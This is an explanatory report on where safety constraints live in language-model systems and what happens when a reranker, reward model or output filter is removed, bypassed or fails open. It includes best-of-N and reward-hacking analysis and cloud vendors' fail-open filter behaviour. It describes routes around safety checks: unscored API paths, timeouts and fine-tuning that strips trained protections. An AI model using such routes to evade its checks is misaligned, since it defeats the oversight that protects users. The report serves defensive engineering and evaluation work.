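# Whether safety constraints survive when an inference-time reward model or reranker is removed

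## Where a safety constraint can be stored

A large language model is a program that continues text. A safety constraint is a limit meant to keep certain text, such as a threat or the recipe for a weapon, from reaching users. Developers can store the constraint in the model itself by training it so that it rarely produces such text. They can instead store it in a reward model, a second model that runs alongside the first and scores several candidate answers to each question. A component called a reranker then passes the highest-scoring answer to the user.

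When everything runs as designed, users may not be able to tell the two arrangements apart. But if the language model runs without the reward model or reranker, what users receive depends on where the developer put the constraint. This can happen when somebody publishes the language model's files, a request reaches the model by a route that skips the scoring step, or the scoring service crashes.

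The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates safeguards "baked into the model parameters" during development from external ones that monitor and control a model in use. Its glossary also distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other parts such as a chat interface or content filters. By these definitions, a constraint learned in training is part of the model itself, while a reranker is part of the surrounding system.

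### How a language model produces an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it draws one token in line with those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer ends. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of many small steps, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$:

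$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.18. Because the model samples tokens at random, the same prompt can give a harmless answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. A safety constraint on the policy therefore concerns how probable harmful answers are.

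The subscript $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine all these probabilities. They are stored in ordinary files, which take up about 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each. Anyone who has the files and enough hardware can run the model. A model is called open-weight if its developer has made these files available for public download. If training has taught the policy to avoid threats, that lesson is stored only in the values of the weights, and the files contain no written rule such as "do not threaten people".

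### What a reward model is

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers usually make one from a language model by adding a small output layer that produces a score instead of next-token probabilities. They then train it on comparisons. Raters mark the better of two answers to the same prompt because, as Lambert points out, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

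The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise choice from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score, $y_c$ the answer the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected, the predicted probability of that choice is

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises $-\log P$ over all the comparisons. $P$ is 0.5 when two answers have equal scores and 0.88 when the chosen answer leads by two points. Because $P$ depends only on the difference between the scores, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. A reward model trained this way can therefore rank answers, but no particular score marks the point where answers become unsafe.

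What the raters judged determines whether the scores relate to safety. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of reward model trained for Sparrow, a DeepMind research chatbot. One kind learned which of several replies people preferred. The other learned from conversations in which raters tried to make the chatbot break a given rule and then recorded whether it had. This rule model estimates the probability of a violation for each of 23 rules, including "Do not make statements which are threatening".

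In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained one scorer on helpfulness labels and another on harmfulness labels, then ranked answers by the helpfulness score minus a multiple of the harmfulness score. When they set the multiple to zero, the top-ranked answers were highly harmful, so a reranker stores a safety constraint only if its scores measure safety.

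Human comparisons are expensive, but language models can also act as raters. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), the reward model for the first chatbot trained by reinforcement learning from AI feedback used a language model's judgments of which answers were less harmful and human judgments of which were more helpful.

### One reward model, two times of use

A developer can use a reward model during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. With PPO, a common algorithm, training requires running four models at once, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025): the policy, a reference copy of it, the reward model, and a critic that helps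 estimate how well the policy is doing. When training ends, the developer saves the policy's weights and can delete the other three models.

The developer can also leave the policy unchanged and apply the same reward model at each use. In best-of-N sampling, the simplest form, the policy writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. Lambert stresses that this does not modify the underlying model. Glaese and colleagues used the same reward models for both reranking and reinforcement learning. They describe reranking as requiring a lot of computation at each use, and reinforcement learning as requiring a lot during training but no extra computation afterwards.

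For example, one of Sparrow's rules bans financial advice, with an exception for general questions about investment. A user might ask whether to put all their savings into one company's shares.

With the reranker in place, the policy writes four answers directly and two search queries. Google Search returns two results for each query, and the policy writes one more answer from each result, for a total of eight. Suppose three of the eight tell the user to buy. The preference model and the rule model score all eight, code combines the scores, and the user sees the highest-scoring answer, ideally one that explains in general terms why people spread their savings. Reranking doesn't change the policy, which is as likely to write "buy" the next time. Without the scoring step, the user would get a single draft, with roughly a three in eight chance that it says to buy.

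In the system that relies on training, the reward models score the policy's answers to many prompts beforehand, and training uses those scores to update the policy's weights. When the user asks about shares, the server needs only those weights. The policy writes one answer. If training worked, it will seldom recommend buying, but nothing checks the answer before the user sees it.

| | Constraint in the weights | Constraint in the reranker |
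|---|---|---|
| Files | Policy weights; tokenizer (the table that converts text to tokens) | The same, plus reward-model weights and the formula that combines scores |
| Services for each request | One server that writes one answer | A server that writes N answers, a server that scores them, and code that returns the winner |
| Role of the reward model in use | None | Scores every candidate answer |
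| Result if the reward model is missing | No change | One unscored answer, or an error |

The last cell depends on what the system is built to do when a safety component stops working. It fails open if it returns the unchecked answer and fails closed if it returns nothing.

Some of the files that the table shows as separate can share weights. Sparrow is based on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. For each reward model, Glaese and colleagues froze the bottom 64 layers and trained only the final 16, so the policy and the reward models could share the frozen layers in memory. Each reward model is in effect an alternative set of top layers, and a copy of the policy works without it.

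### Rerankers and output filters

Much of the evidence from commercial products concerns output filters, which are classifiers that block answers that look unsafe, rather than reward models or rerankers. Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with filters on inputs and outputs. Best-of-N is also used commercially. Lambert mentions related techniques in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, but those products use the extra computation to answer the user's query rather than to enforce safety.

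A filter has a threshold and can refuse. A plain reranker has to return something. If all eight drafts break the rule, the user gets whichever of the eight scored highest. Even when a clean draft is available, the reranker may pass over it, because it weighs safety against other qualities. Sparrow's combined score was

$$R_{\text{rerank}} = \frac{e^{R_{pr}}}{e^{R_{pr}} + e^{\bar{R}_{pr}}} \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} R_{\text{rule}_i} \right)^{1/n}$$

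where $R_{pr}$ is the answer's preference score, $\bar{R}_{pr}$ is the average preference score on a validation set, and $R_{\text{rule}_i}$ is the estimated probability that the answer follows rule $i$. Take 23 rules and an answer that almost certainly breaks one of them (0.01) and follows the rest (1). The bracket comes to 0.82. If that answer's preference score is one point above average, the fraction is 0.73 and the total is 0.60. An answer of average appeal that breaks no rule scores 0.50 and loses. The inputs are invented, and real scores would be messier, but nothing in the formula rules this out.

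Some methods combine a filter with a reranker. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) considers a procedure that removes candidate answers whose learned safety score, between 0 and 1, falls below a threshold, then ranks the rest by reward. The procedure can abstain if no candidate qualifies. It still depends on the learned score, and the paper uses "safety hacking" to describe answers that pass the threshold but violate the true constraint.

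Rerankers and filters both sit outside the model's weights, so removing either one leaves the policy unchanged. Evidence that people can bypass a product's filter is therefore relevant to rerankers too. Measurements of how much harm a working filter prevents do not apply to rerankers, because a reranker that never refuses will let different content through.

### Removal and modification

People who ask whether a safeguard "survives" may be asking about removal or modification. In removal, the policy runs with its weights unchanged and no reward model, reranker or filter around it. We call this the bare policy. In modification, somebody changes the weights, for instance by fine-tuning (further training on new data). Removal takes no skill and can happen by accident. Modification takes data, some computing power and access to the weights or to a service that will train them, but a developer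 who fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its safety training accidentally.

Discussions of open-weight models tend to treat removal and modification as one thing, because publishing the weights makes both possible. Bengio and colleagues list, in a single sentence, fine-tuning a model for harmful uses, removing the parts of the code that prevent such uses, and undoing earlier safety training. Deleting code is removal, and the other two are modification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise mentions the misuse safeguards that developers add to closed models alongside those models' refusals of certain requests, and concludes that open-weight models "cannot be effectively safeguarded in these ways". However, a refusal that comes from training is stored in the weights, so it is still there when someone downloads the model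 and runs it unmodified.

The two events can also occur separately. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work in which researchers used this route to strip a model's trained-in protections. This changed the weights without anyone releasing them. If the company had kept a reranker in front of that model, the reranker would still have scored answers, though it would have had worse drafts to choose from. In the opposite case, a serving fault removes the reranker and leaves the weights unchanged.

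The common view is that a constraint held in a reranker is lost when the reranker is removed, while a constraint trained into the weights stays but may be shallow. The *Accessibility Model* paper states the second point strongly, calling safety behavior that comes from fine-tuning "shallow and cheaply reversible when weights are available". "Shallow" here means easy to undo, but in a narrower technical sense it means that safety training has changed mainly the first few tokens of the policy's answers.

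Removing a reranker removes only the part of the constraint that the reranker supplied. Chittepu and colleagues applied their reranker to models that had general instruction training but no separate safety training, so little protection would remain without it. The best version of Sparrow would lose much less, because its reranker was added to a policy already trained against the same rules. A constraint trained into the policy survives the removal of the reward model almost by definition, because the policy normally runs without it. It remains unclear how much of the reward model's judgement reached the weights, and how much further training it would take to remove it.

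## How best-of-N reranking blocks harmful answers

Best-of-N sampling makes a system safer by discarding bad drafts. The policy goes on writing harmful answers as often as before, but fewer of them reach the user. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, set the method out in three steps, for a prompt $x$, a policy $\pi$ and a reward model $r$:

1. Draw $N$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$ independently from $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$.
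2. Compute the score $r(x, y_i)$ of each answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

"Independently" means that the policy starts each draft afresh from the prompt, without seeing the other drafts.

### With a perfect scorer

Suppose the policy answers a certain prompt harmfully with probability $p$, and the reward model scores every safe answer above every harmful one. The user then gets a harmful answer only if all $N$ drafts are harmful. Because the drafts are independent, this happens with probability $p^N$.

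If $p$ = 20%, the harm rate is $0.2^4 = 0.0016$, or 0.16%, with four drafts and about seven in a trillion with sixteen.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and an average can hide large differences between prompts. If half the prompts have a harm rate of 40% and the other half have none, the average is 20%, but reranking four drafts lowers it only to 1.28%, eight times the figure above. If one prompt in five always produces a harmful answer and the rest never do, reranking changes nothing. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured the same effect in mathematics. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average problem 27% of the time, which would give it a 96% chance of at least one correct solution in ten tries if all the problems were equally hard. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

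Reranking also needs at least one safe draft to choose from. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) points out that searching through a policy's answers cannot recover good ones that the policy hardly ever writes. If 99% of drafts are harmful, there is a 53% chance that all 64 drafts in a batch are harmful.

### With a scorer that makes mistakes

Now suppose that the scorer simply passes or flags each draft. It wrongly passes 5% of harmful drafts and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The system picks at random among the drafts that pass. If none passes, it picks at random among all of them, since a plain reranker has to return something. With $p$ still at 20%, a single draft has these probabilities:

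| | Passed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 |
| Safe | 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 |
| Total | 0.77 | 0.23 |

A draft that passes is harmful with probability 0.01/0.77, or 1.3%. A flagged draft is harmful with probability 0.19/0.23, or 83%. The scorer flags all $N$ drafts with probability $0.23^N$, so the harm rate is

$$H_N = \left(1 - 0.23^N\right)\frac{0.01}{0.77} + 0.23^N \, \frac{0.19}{0.23}$$

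At $N = 1$ this gives 20%, as it should, because there is only one draft. At $N = 4$ the first term is 1.30% and the second is 0.23%, for a total of about 1.5%. As $N$ grows, the second term vanishes and the harm rate levels off near 1.3%. More drafts can't lower it further, because they add more harmful answers that pass as well as more safe ones.

Iyengar derives the same result for correct answers. If $a$ is the chance that a draft is both correct and accepted, and $s$ the chance that it is accepted, a random choice among accepted drafts is correct with probability $\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$, which never exceeds $a/s$. Replacing "correct" with "harmful" gives the first term of $H_N$. There is no second term because Iyengar's system returns nothing when no draft passes. In the running example, such a system has a harm rate of 1.0% with one draft and 1.3% with many. The rate rises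 because the system refuses 23% of the time with one draft, and less often with more. Refusing can be the right choice. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) finds that if the penalty for wrong answers that slip past the checker is high enough, the best number of samples is zero.

A system can also keep drawing drafts until one passes, which *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) calls rewind-and-repeat. In the running example, this method reaches the same 1.3% with an average of 1.3 drafts. Once one or two drafts have passed, the scorer's accuracy matters far more than $N$.

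The 1.3% floor also depends on the prompt. With the same scorer, the floor is 0.11% for a prompt where 2% of drafts are harmful, and 32% where 90% are. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes this pattern in mathematical reasoning, where a solution that passes the checker after many failed attempts is more likely to be a false pass. A reranker is therefore least reliable on the prompts that most often produce harmful answers, including those that attackers write to produce them.

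Adding scorers helps less when they make the same mistakes. If two scorers made independent mistakes, only 0.25% of harmful drafts would get past both. But in Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems got past at least six of eight language-model judges. Scorers with similar training may likewise miss the same harmful answers.

### How far reranking moves the answers

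Reranking changes the distribution of answers that users receive. Researchers measure the size of this change by KL divergence. If $\pi_N$ is the distribution of best-of-N answers, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_N}\left[\log \frac{\pi_N(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Many papers have used a simple formula for best-of-N:

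$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This comes to 0.64 nats at $N = 4$, 1.84 at $N = 16$ and 3.17 at $N = 64$. The papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound.

Their proof sorts all possible answers by score and lays them along a line from 0 to 1, giving each answer a segment as long as its probability. Drawing an answer from the policy is then the same as picking a random point on the line and seeing which segment it falls in. Best-of-N picks $N$ random points and keeps the one furthest to the right. That point lies below $u$ with probability $u^N$, so its density is $N u^{N-1}$, and its divergence from a uniformly random point is

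$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula therefore gives the exact divergence of the points, but the user receives an answer, which depends only on the segment containing the winning point. Within each segment, the winning point tends to lie towards the right-hand end, which adds to the divergence of the points without affecting the answers. The added part is a KL divergence times a probability, so it can't be negative. The divergence of the answers is therefore at most the formula's value.

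The formula can give a value far above the true divergence. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As $N$ grows, best-of-N returns the better output almost every time. The true divergence therefore approaches $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. In the running example with a perfect scorer that only separates safe from harmful, the true divergence at $N = 4$ is 0.21 nats, a third of what the formula gives, and it never exceeds 0.22 nats.

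The formula is nearly exact when every possible answer is very improbable. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the gap is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. Questions that call for long answers usually meet this condition, because a long answer's probability is a product of many token probabilities, but a question such as "What is the capital of France?" often does not.

### Why more drafts can make answers worse

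The pass-or-flag scorer is a simplification, because a real reranker returns the draft with the highest score. The more drafts there are, the more likely the reward model has overrated the winner. As $N$ grows, the winning score keeps rising, while the real quality of the winning answers levels off and may then fall. This effect is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat this as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring incorrect one. Their reasoning carries over to safe and harmful answers. Suppose that the scores of safe drafts follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$, and those of harmful drafts a bell curve with $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$. With few drafts, the higher mean usually wins. With many, the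 winner comes from the far end of one of the curves, and the wider curve reaches further. If safe answers score higher on average but harmful scores are more spread out, reranking helps at first and then does damage. The highest harmful score catches up with the highest safe one at roughly

$$N^{\star} = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_s - \mu_h)^2}{2(\sigma_h - \sigma_s)^2}\right)$$

In an invented example, scores for safe drafts have mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and scores for harmful drafts have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The policy still writes harmful drafts 20% of the time. The table compares the resulting harm rates with those of the two earlier scorers.

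| Drafts | Perfect scorer | Pass-or-flag scorer with 5% errors | Highest score wins, harmful scores more spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 1.5% | 3.7% |
| 16 | almost 0 | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| 64 | almost 0 | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 1.3% | 20% |

In the last column, the harm rate is lowest, at about 3.5%, with six to eight drafts, and a thousand drafts are no safer than one. The formula gives an $N^{\star}$ of 90, but Yano and colleagues present it as a rough scale for the crossover, not the best number of drafts.

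Whether real safety scores follow this pattern has to be measured. Yano and colleagues applied six reward models to mathematics and coding problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem and a model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers were often more spread out, the combination that produces over-optimisation. They did not test harmfulness, but a developer with enough labelled answers could make the same comparison with a safety reward model.

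There is plenty of other evidence for over-optimisation, though most of it also concerns general quality or correctness. Later work builds on an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which a "gold-standard" reward model stood in for human raters and labelled the data used to train other reward models. The researchers optimised answers against the trained models and used the gold-standard model to check whether the answers had improved. Gold-standard scores rose and then fell with both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. When Lin and Zhang raised $N$ from 2 to 48 on a multi-subject exam, accuracy peaked and then declined while the reward kept climbing. Sometimes performance stalls instead of declining. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), selection by a reward model stopped improving at around 100 samples, although the chance that at least one sample was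 correct kept rising past 95%.

Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-N can get worse once $N$ passes a critical threshold, which depends on the reward model's error and on how often the policy writes good answers. More training data for the reward model should raise the safe limit, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

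$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, optimising harder brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. By this rule, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 12%.

Several methods reduce the problem. One is to choose at random among the high-scoring drafts, with better odds for higher scores, so that a single overrated draft isn't always selected. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots and found a modest benefit. Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm that limits the influence of very high scores, and prove that its performance does not degrade as $N$ grows. A developer can also combine several reward models, which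 reduces reward hacking without eliminating it, according to work reviewed in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). The simplest precaution is to keep $N$ small, since most of the benefit in the running example comes from the first four drafts.

### What is left when the reranker is gone

Best-of-N with $N = 1$ is the same as sampling from the policy. If the reward model is missing because of a weight release, an API bypass or a serving error, and the system returns a single unscored draft, the harm rate goes back to 20%. It returns to exactly that rate if the prompts and sampling settings are the same, because the reranker never changed the policy's weights. The KL divergence from the policy also returns to zero.

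Harmful answers increase more when the reranker being removed was more accurate. At $N = 4$, they become 125 times as common without the perfect scorer and 13 times as common without the scorer that makes 5% errors. A developer who measures only the reranked system would see a harmful-answer rate of 0.16% or 1.5% and could not tell that the policy's own rate is 20%.

Such a system loses only the reranker's reduction in the harm rate, from 20% to 0.16% or 1.5%. If earlier safety training had brought the policy's harm rate down from 60% to 20%, that improvement would remain. Safety that comes from a system prompt, a standing instruction that the software places before the user's text, also remains as long as the software adds that prompt. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them with other software would have to supply the prompt again.

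Safety training and reranking therefore work well together. If training cuts the policy's harm rate from 20% to 2%, the lowest harm rate that reranking can reach with the imperfect scorer falls from 1.3% to 0.11%. If the reranker is then removed, the harm rate is 2% rather than 20%.

### Reward-guided decoding

A reward model can also step in earlier, while the policy is still writing. In token-level reward-guided decoding, the system adjusts the probability of each possible next token according to how the reward model scores the text so far. Chittepu and colleagues give the general rule, in which $y_{1:t}$ is the answer up to and including token $t$ and $w$ sets the strength of the guidance:

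$$\pi_{\text{guided}}(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1}) \propto \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1}) \, \exp\big(w \, r(x, y_{1:t})\big)$$

Suppose the policy assigns probabilities of 60% and 40% to two possible next tokens. The first leads towards a harmful answer and gets a score of −1, and the second gets +1. With $w = 1$, the guided probabilities are 17% and 83%.

Using the reward model during generation can steer the policy towards answers it would seldom write unaided, so the system doesn't depend on a safe draft turning up by chance. But the reward model then has to judge unfinished text. Reproducing the exact effect of scoring whole answers would require averaging over every possible continuation at each step, which isn't feasible, so practical methods approximate it. ARGS scores partial answers with a reward model trained only on complete ones. PARGS trains on partial answers, assuming that each deserves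 the same label as the full answer it came from. CD-Q trains a model to predict the reward that the finished answer will get. Chittepu and colleagues consider CD-Q the most principled of the three, and it performed best in their tests. Other methods work on segments of several tokens or, like Lin and Zhang's, use the reward model to suggest tokens to insert where the policy is uncertain.

None of these methods changes the policy's weights. If the reward model is removed or $w$ is set to zero, the two tokens in the example return to 60% and 40%, and the system reverts to the bare policy, as it does when best-of-N loses its reranker. If the reward model fails partway through an answer, the policy writes the rest without guidance, though the guided opening may still influence it.

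## Weight release, direct access and serving errors

A reranker protects only the people whose answers pass through it. In the running example, a perfect scorer choosing among four drafts cuts the harm rate from 20% to 0.16%. If a share $b$ of answers skips the reranker, the overall harm rate is a mixture of the two:

$$H = (1-b)\,H_{\text{with}} + b\,H_{\text{without}}$$

With $b$ = 1%, this comes to 0.99 × 0.16% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.36%, more than double the rate when the reranker is always in place. Over half of the harmful answers come from the 1% of requests that skip the reranker.

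With the scorer that errs 5% of the time, losing the reranker for 1% of requests raises the overall harm rate only from 1.5% to 1.7%. The harm rate doubles when $b$ reaches 0.8% with the perfect scorer and about 8% with the imperfect one.

The formula uses one pair of harm rates for all requests, but requests that skip the reranker may differ from the rest. Long answers probably take longer to score and so time out more often, and an unscored route may attract people who want harmful answers. $H_{\text{without}}$ should then be the bare policy's harm rate on the requests that skip the reranker. If that rate is 40% instead of 20%, the total in the example rises to 0.56%.

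For someone who runs downloaded weights without the reranker, $b$ is 1. An API bypass sets $b$ to 1 on one route and does not change it on the others. With serving errors, $b$ varies with how reliably the scoring service is working.

Most public evidence on bypasses and serving errors comes from cloud companies' documentation of filters that check prompts or answers. None of the cases below involves a reranker, but a reranker can fail in the same ways because it is also an extra step that can be slow, unreachable or missing from a route.

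### Weight release

When a developer publishes a policy's weights, the release includes everything the policy learned in training. It includes the reranker only if the developer also publishes the reward model and the code that combines the scores, and even then the recipients decide whether to run it. They may leave it out because generating four drafts takes about four times as much computation as generating one, the reward model needs its own memory, and standard software for running a downloaded model loads one set of weights and returns one answer.

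The developer has no direct way to notice, because a copy on somebody else's computer sends no logs back. Recipients may not notice either if the developer published safety figures only for the reranked system.

After a developer releases a model's weights, it can delete the download page or publish a safer version, but existing copies go on working. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that Anthropic automatically screens queries to its own models and can shut down accounts, whereas downloaded models have no such filters and nobody can revoke access to them. A company that hosts the released model can put a reranker or filter in front of it, but this protects only that company's customers. If a tenth of all the policy's answers came from downloaded copies without a reranker or filter, the average harm rate would be 2.1%, thirteen times the rate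 on the developer's own service.

Developers should therefore measure the bare policy before release. OpenAI went further when it assessed the risks of releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how it fine-tuned copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested those copies. A developer who only wants to know how losing the reranker would affect safety can run a much simpler test, measuring the harm rate of single, unscored drafts.

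### API bypass

One policy may have several APIs (application programming interfaces), through which other software sends it prompts. The public API might use the reranker, while an internal one that staff use for testing or bulk jobs might bypass it to save money or to measure the policy by itself. A partner that hosts the model in its own data centres may have the policy's weights but not the reward model. A thief who copies the weights is in the same position as someone who downloads a public release.

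In all these cases the policy keeps its training but loses the reranker. Whether a route is protected depends on where the reranker runs. If it is built into one application, any other application that calls the same policy gets unscored drafts, but if it runs on the server in front of the policy, every caller of that server gets scored answers.

Google offers a version of each arrangement for Model Armor, which screens prompts to its Gemini models and the models' answers. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, customers can attach a screening template to an individual request or set a "floor" for a whole project. The floor covers every call to the main text-generation method, even if the caller asks for no screening. A customer who has set up neither of these, nor the platform's own safety filters, gets "only baseline model behaviors",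 which this report calls the bare policy.

Other providers document routes that skip a check. Microsoft filters the output of certain models on its Azure cloud by default, but according to its *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, customers who reach such a model through an API other than the Model Inference API get no content filtering unless they set it up separately. The data company Databricks lets customers attach policies that check requests and responses, but its *Service policies for AI securables* lists an exception for "passthrough" requests, which its gateway forwards unchanged to the model's provider. These are documented settings rather than security flaws, but they become dangerous when an organisation assumes that a check on one route covers them all.

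A developer can check its own servers for requests that bypass the reward model by comparing the number of answers the policy generates with the number the reward model scores. Best-of-N scores every draft, so the two counts should be about equal. If the policy generates more, some requests are bypassing the reward model. When a partner hosts the model, the partner holds the logs, and the developer sees only what the contract provides for. If the weights are stolen, the developer may never find out.

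A developer can easily fix an internal endpoint that bypasses the reranker by closing it or putting the reranker in front of it. A partner can install the missing components. The developer cannot recall weights once they have been stolen or published.

### Timeouts and outages

In a serving error, the request is routed correctly but the reranker fails. The serving software waits a fixed time for the reranker's scores, then must return either an answer without them or no answer at all. The policy's weights are unchanged, and protection normally returns when the scoring service recovers, but answers sent in the meantime can't be withdrawn.

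These failures tend to cluster. According to *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, operators usually give a safety classifier only a fraction of the main model's capacity, so it saturates first when traffic spikes. A reranker is probably more exposed, because it scores N answers per request where a filter checks one. An average $b$ of 1% could mean that one request in a hundred times out all month, or that the reranker is completely down for about seven hours and works perfectly the rest of the month. If traffic is steady, the average harm rate is the same in both cases, but in the second it is 20% during the outage.

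If the content filtering system on Microsoft's Azure service is down or can't finish in time, "your request still completes without content filtering", according to the 2026 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response contains the generated text and carries status code 200, which normally signals success. The only sign of the failure is an error object among the filter results, with the code "content_filter_error" and the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft's *Content filtering*, from October 2024, describes the same behaviour.

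The end user of an Azure application can't see that object, but the application's developer can, and Microsoft recommends checking for it. An application that checks only the status code passes on the unfiltered answer, but one that discards any answer accompanied by the error fails closed, even though the service itself fails open.

Google's integration also fails open. If Model Armor is temporarily unreachable, has an internal error or is not available in the region, the platform skips screening and continues with the request. Google Cloud acknowledges that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses. Some configuration mistakes, such as naming a template that doesn't exist in the region, do stop the request. Skipped checks are harder to spot than on Azure. The testing company Promptfoo points out in *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* that a normal answer with no block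 signal does not prove that the screening ran. Customers have to turn on logging and count the skipped checks in the logs, possibly long after the user has read the answer.

Databricks made the opposite choice in its AI gateway, which blocks a request if the guardrail call fails, times out or returns something the gateway can't read. *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* describes a guardrail as a second language model that judges a prompt or an answer. The gateway makes up to two attempts of 15 seconds each to get a verdict. When those fail, the error message names the guardrail responsible, so the failure is easy to notice, but small administrative changes can cause it. For example, if the owner of a custom evaluator loses access to the underlying model, the guardrail's calls fail and the gateway blocks the requests that guardrail protects.

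Cloudflare's AI Gateway sits between applications and models and can check for categories of hazard such as violent crime. The customer's settings determine what happens when the checking model doesn't respond. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, the gateway blocks the request if the customer has set at least one category to "block". If categories are set only to "flag", the request goes ahead unchecked. A customer who picks "flag" as the gentler response to unsafe content therefore also lets requests through when the check fails.

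Cloudflare has also reported actual failures, including "intermittent failures in unsafe topic detection" in *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026), posted on its status page on 27 October 2026. Three minutes later, it posted that it had identified the problem and was working on a fix. According to Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection*, the detector examines incoming prompts rather than answers and sets a field to "true" when it finds an unsafe topic. Cloudflare did not report in either notice whether unsafe prompts had reached any models. That would depend partly on customers' own rules, since a rule that blocks a prompt only when the field is "true" won't block it if the detector fails to set the field.

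Pingoru's *AI Gateway Prompts not scanned for DLP* (2026) records an earlier incident involving a different check. On 26 May 2026, Cloudflare's AI Gateway failed for 21 minutes to scan certain prompts correctly for confidential data. If a reranker that fails open were completely out for that long in a month of steady traffic, $b$ would be 0.05%, and the average harm rate would rise only from 0.16% to 0.17%. The monthly average would barely show the outage, even though one answer in five would be harmful during it.

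### Wrong scores and wrong settings

A scoring component can also keep running but return useless scores, as happened in a large Cloudflare outage unrelated to language models. Prince (2025) reports in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used by a model that scores how likely each web request is to come from a bot. The newer version of Cloudflare's proxy software, which handles customers' traffic, could not load the file and returned error pages. The older version stayed up but gave every request a score of zero. Under customers' rules, a zero indicated a bot, so sites that blocked bots would have turned away real visitors.

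If a reranker gives all four drafts the same score, its choice no longer depends on what they contain, and the harm rate returns to the bare policy's 20%. No component reports an error, and every request still gets a fluent answer. If a configuration mistake makes the system return the lowest-scoring draft instead of the highest, a perfect scorer will cause it to return a harmful draft whenever there is one. The harm rate is then $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%, nearly three times that of the bare policy.

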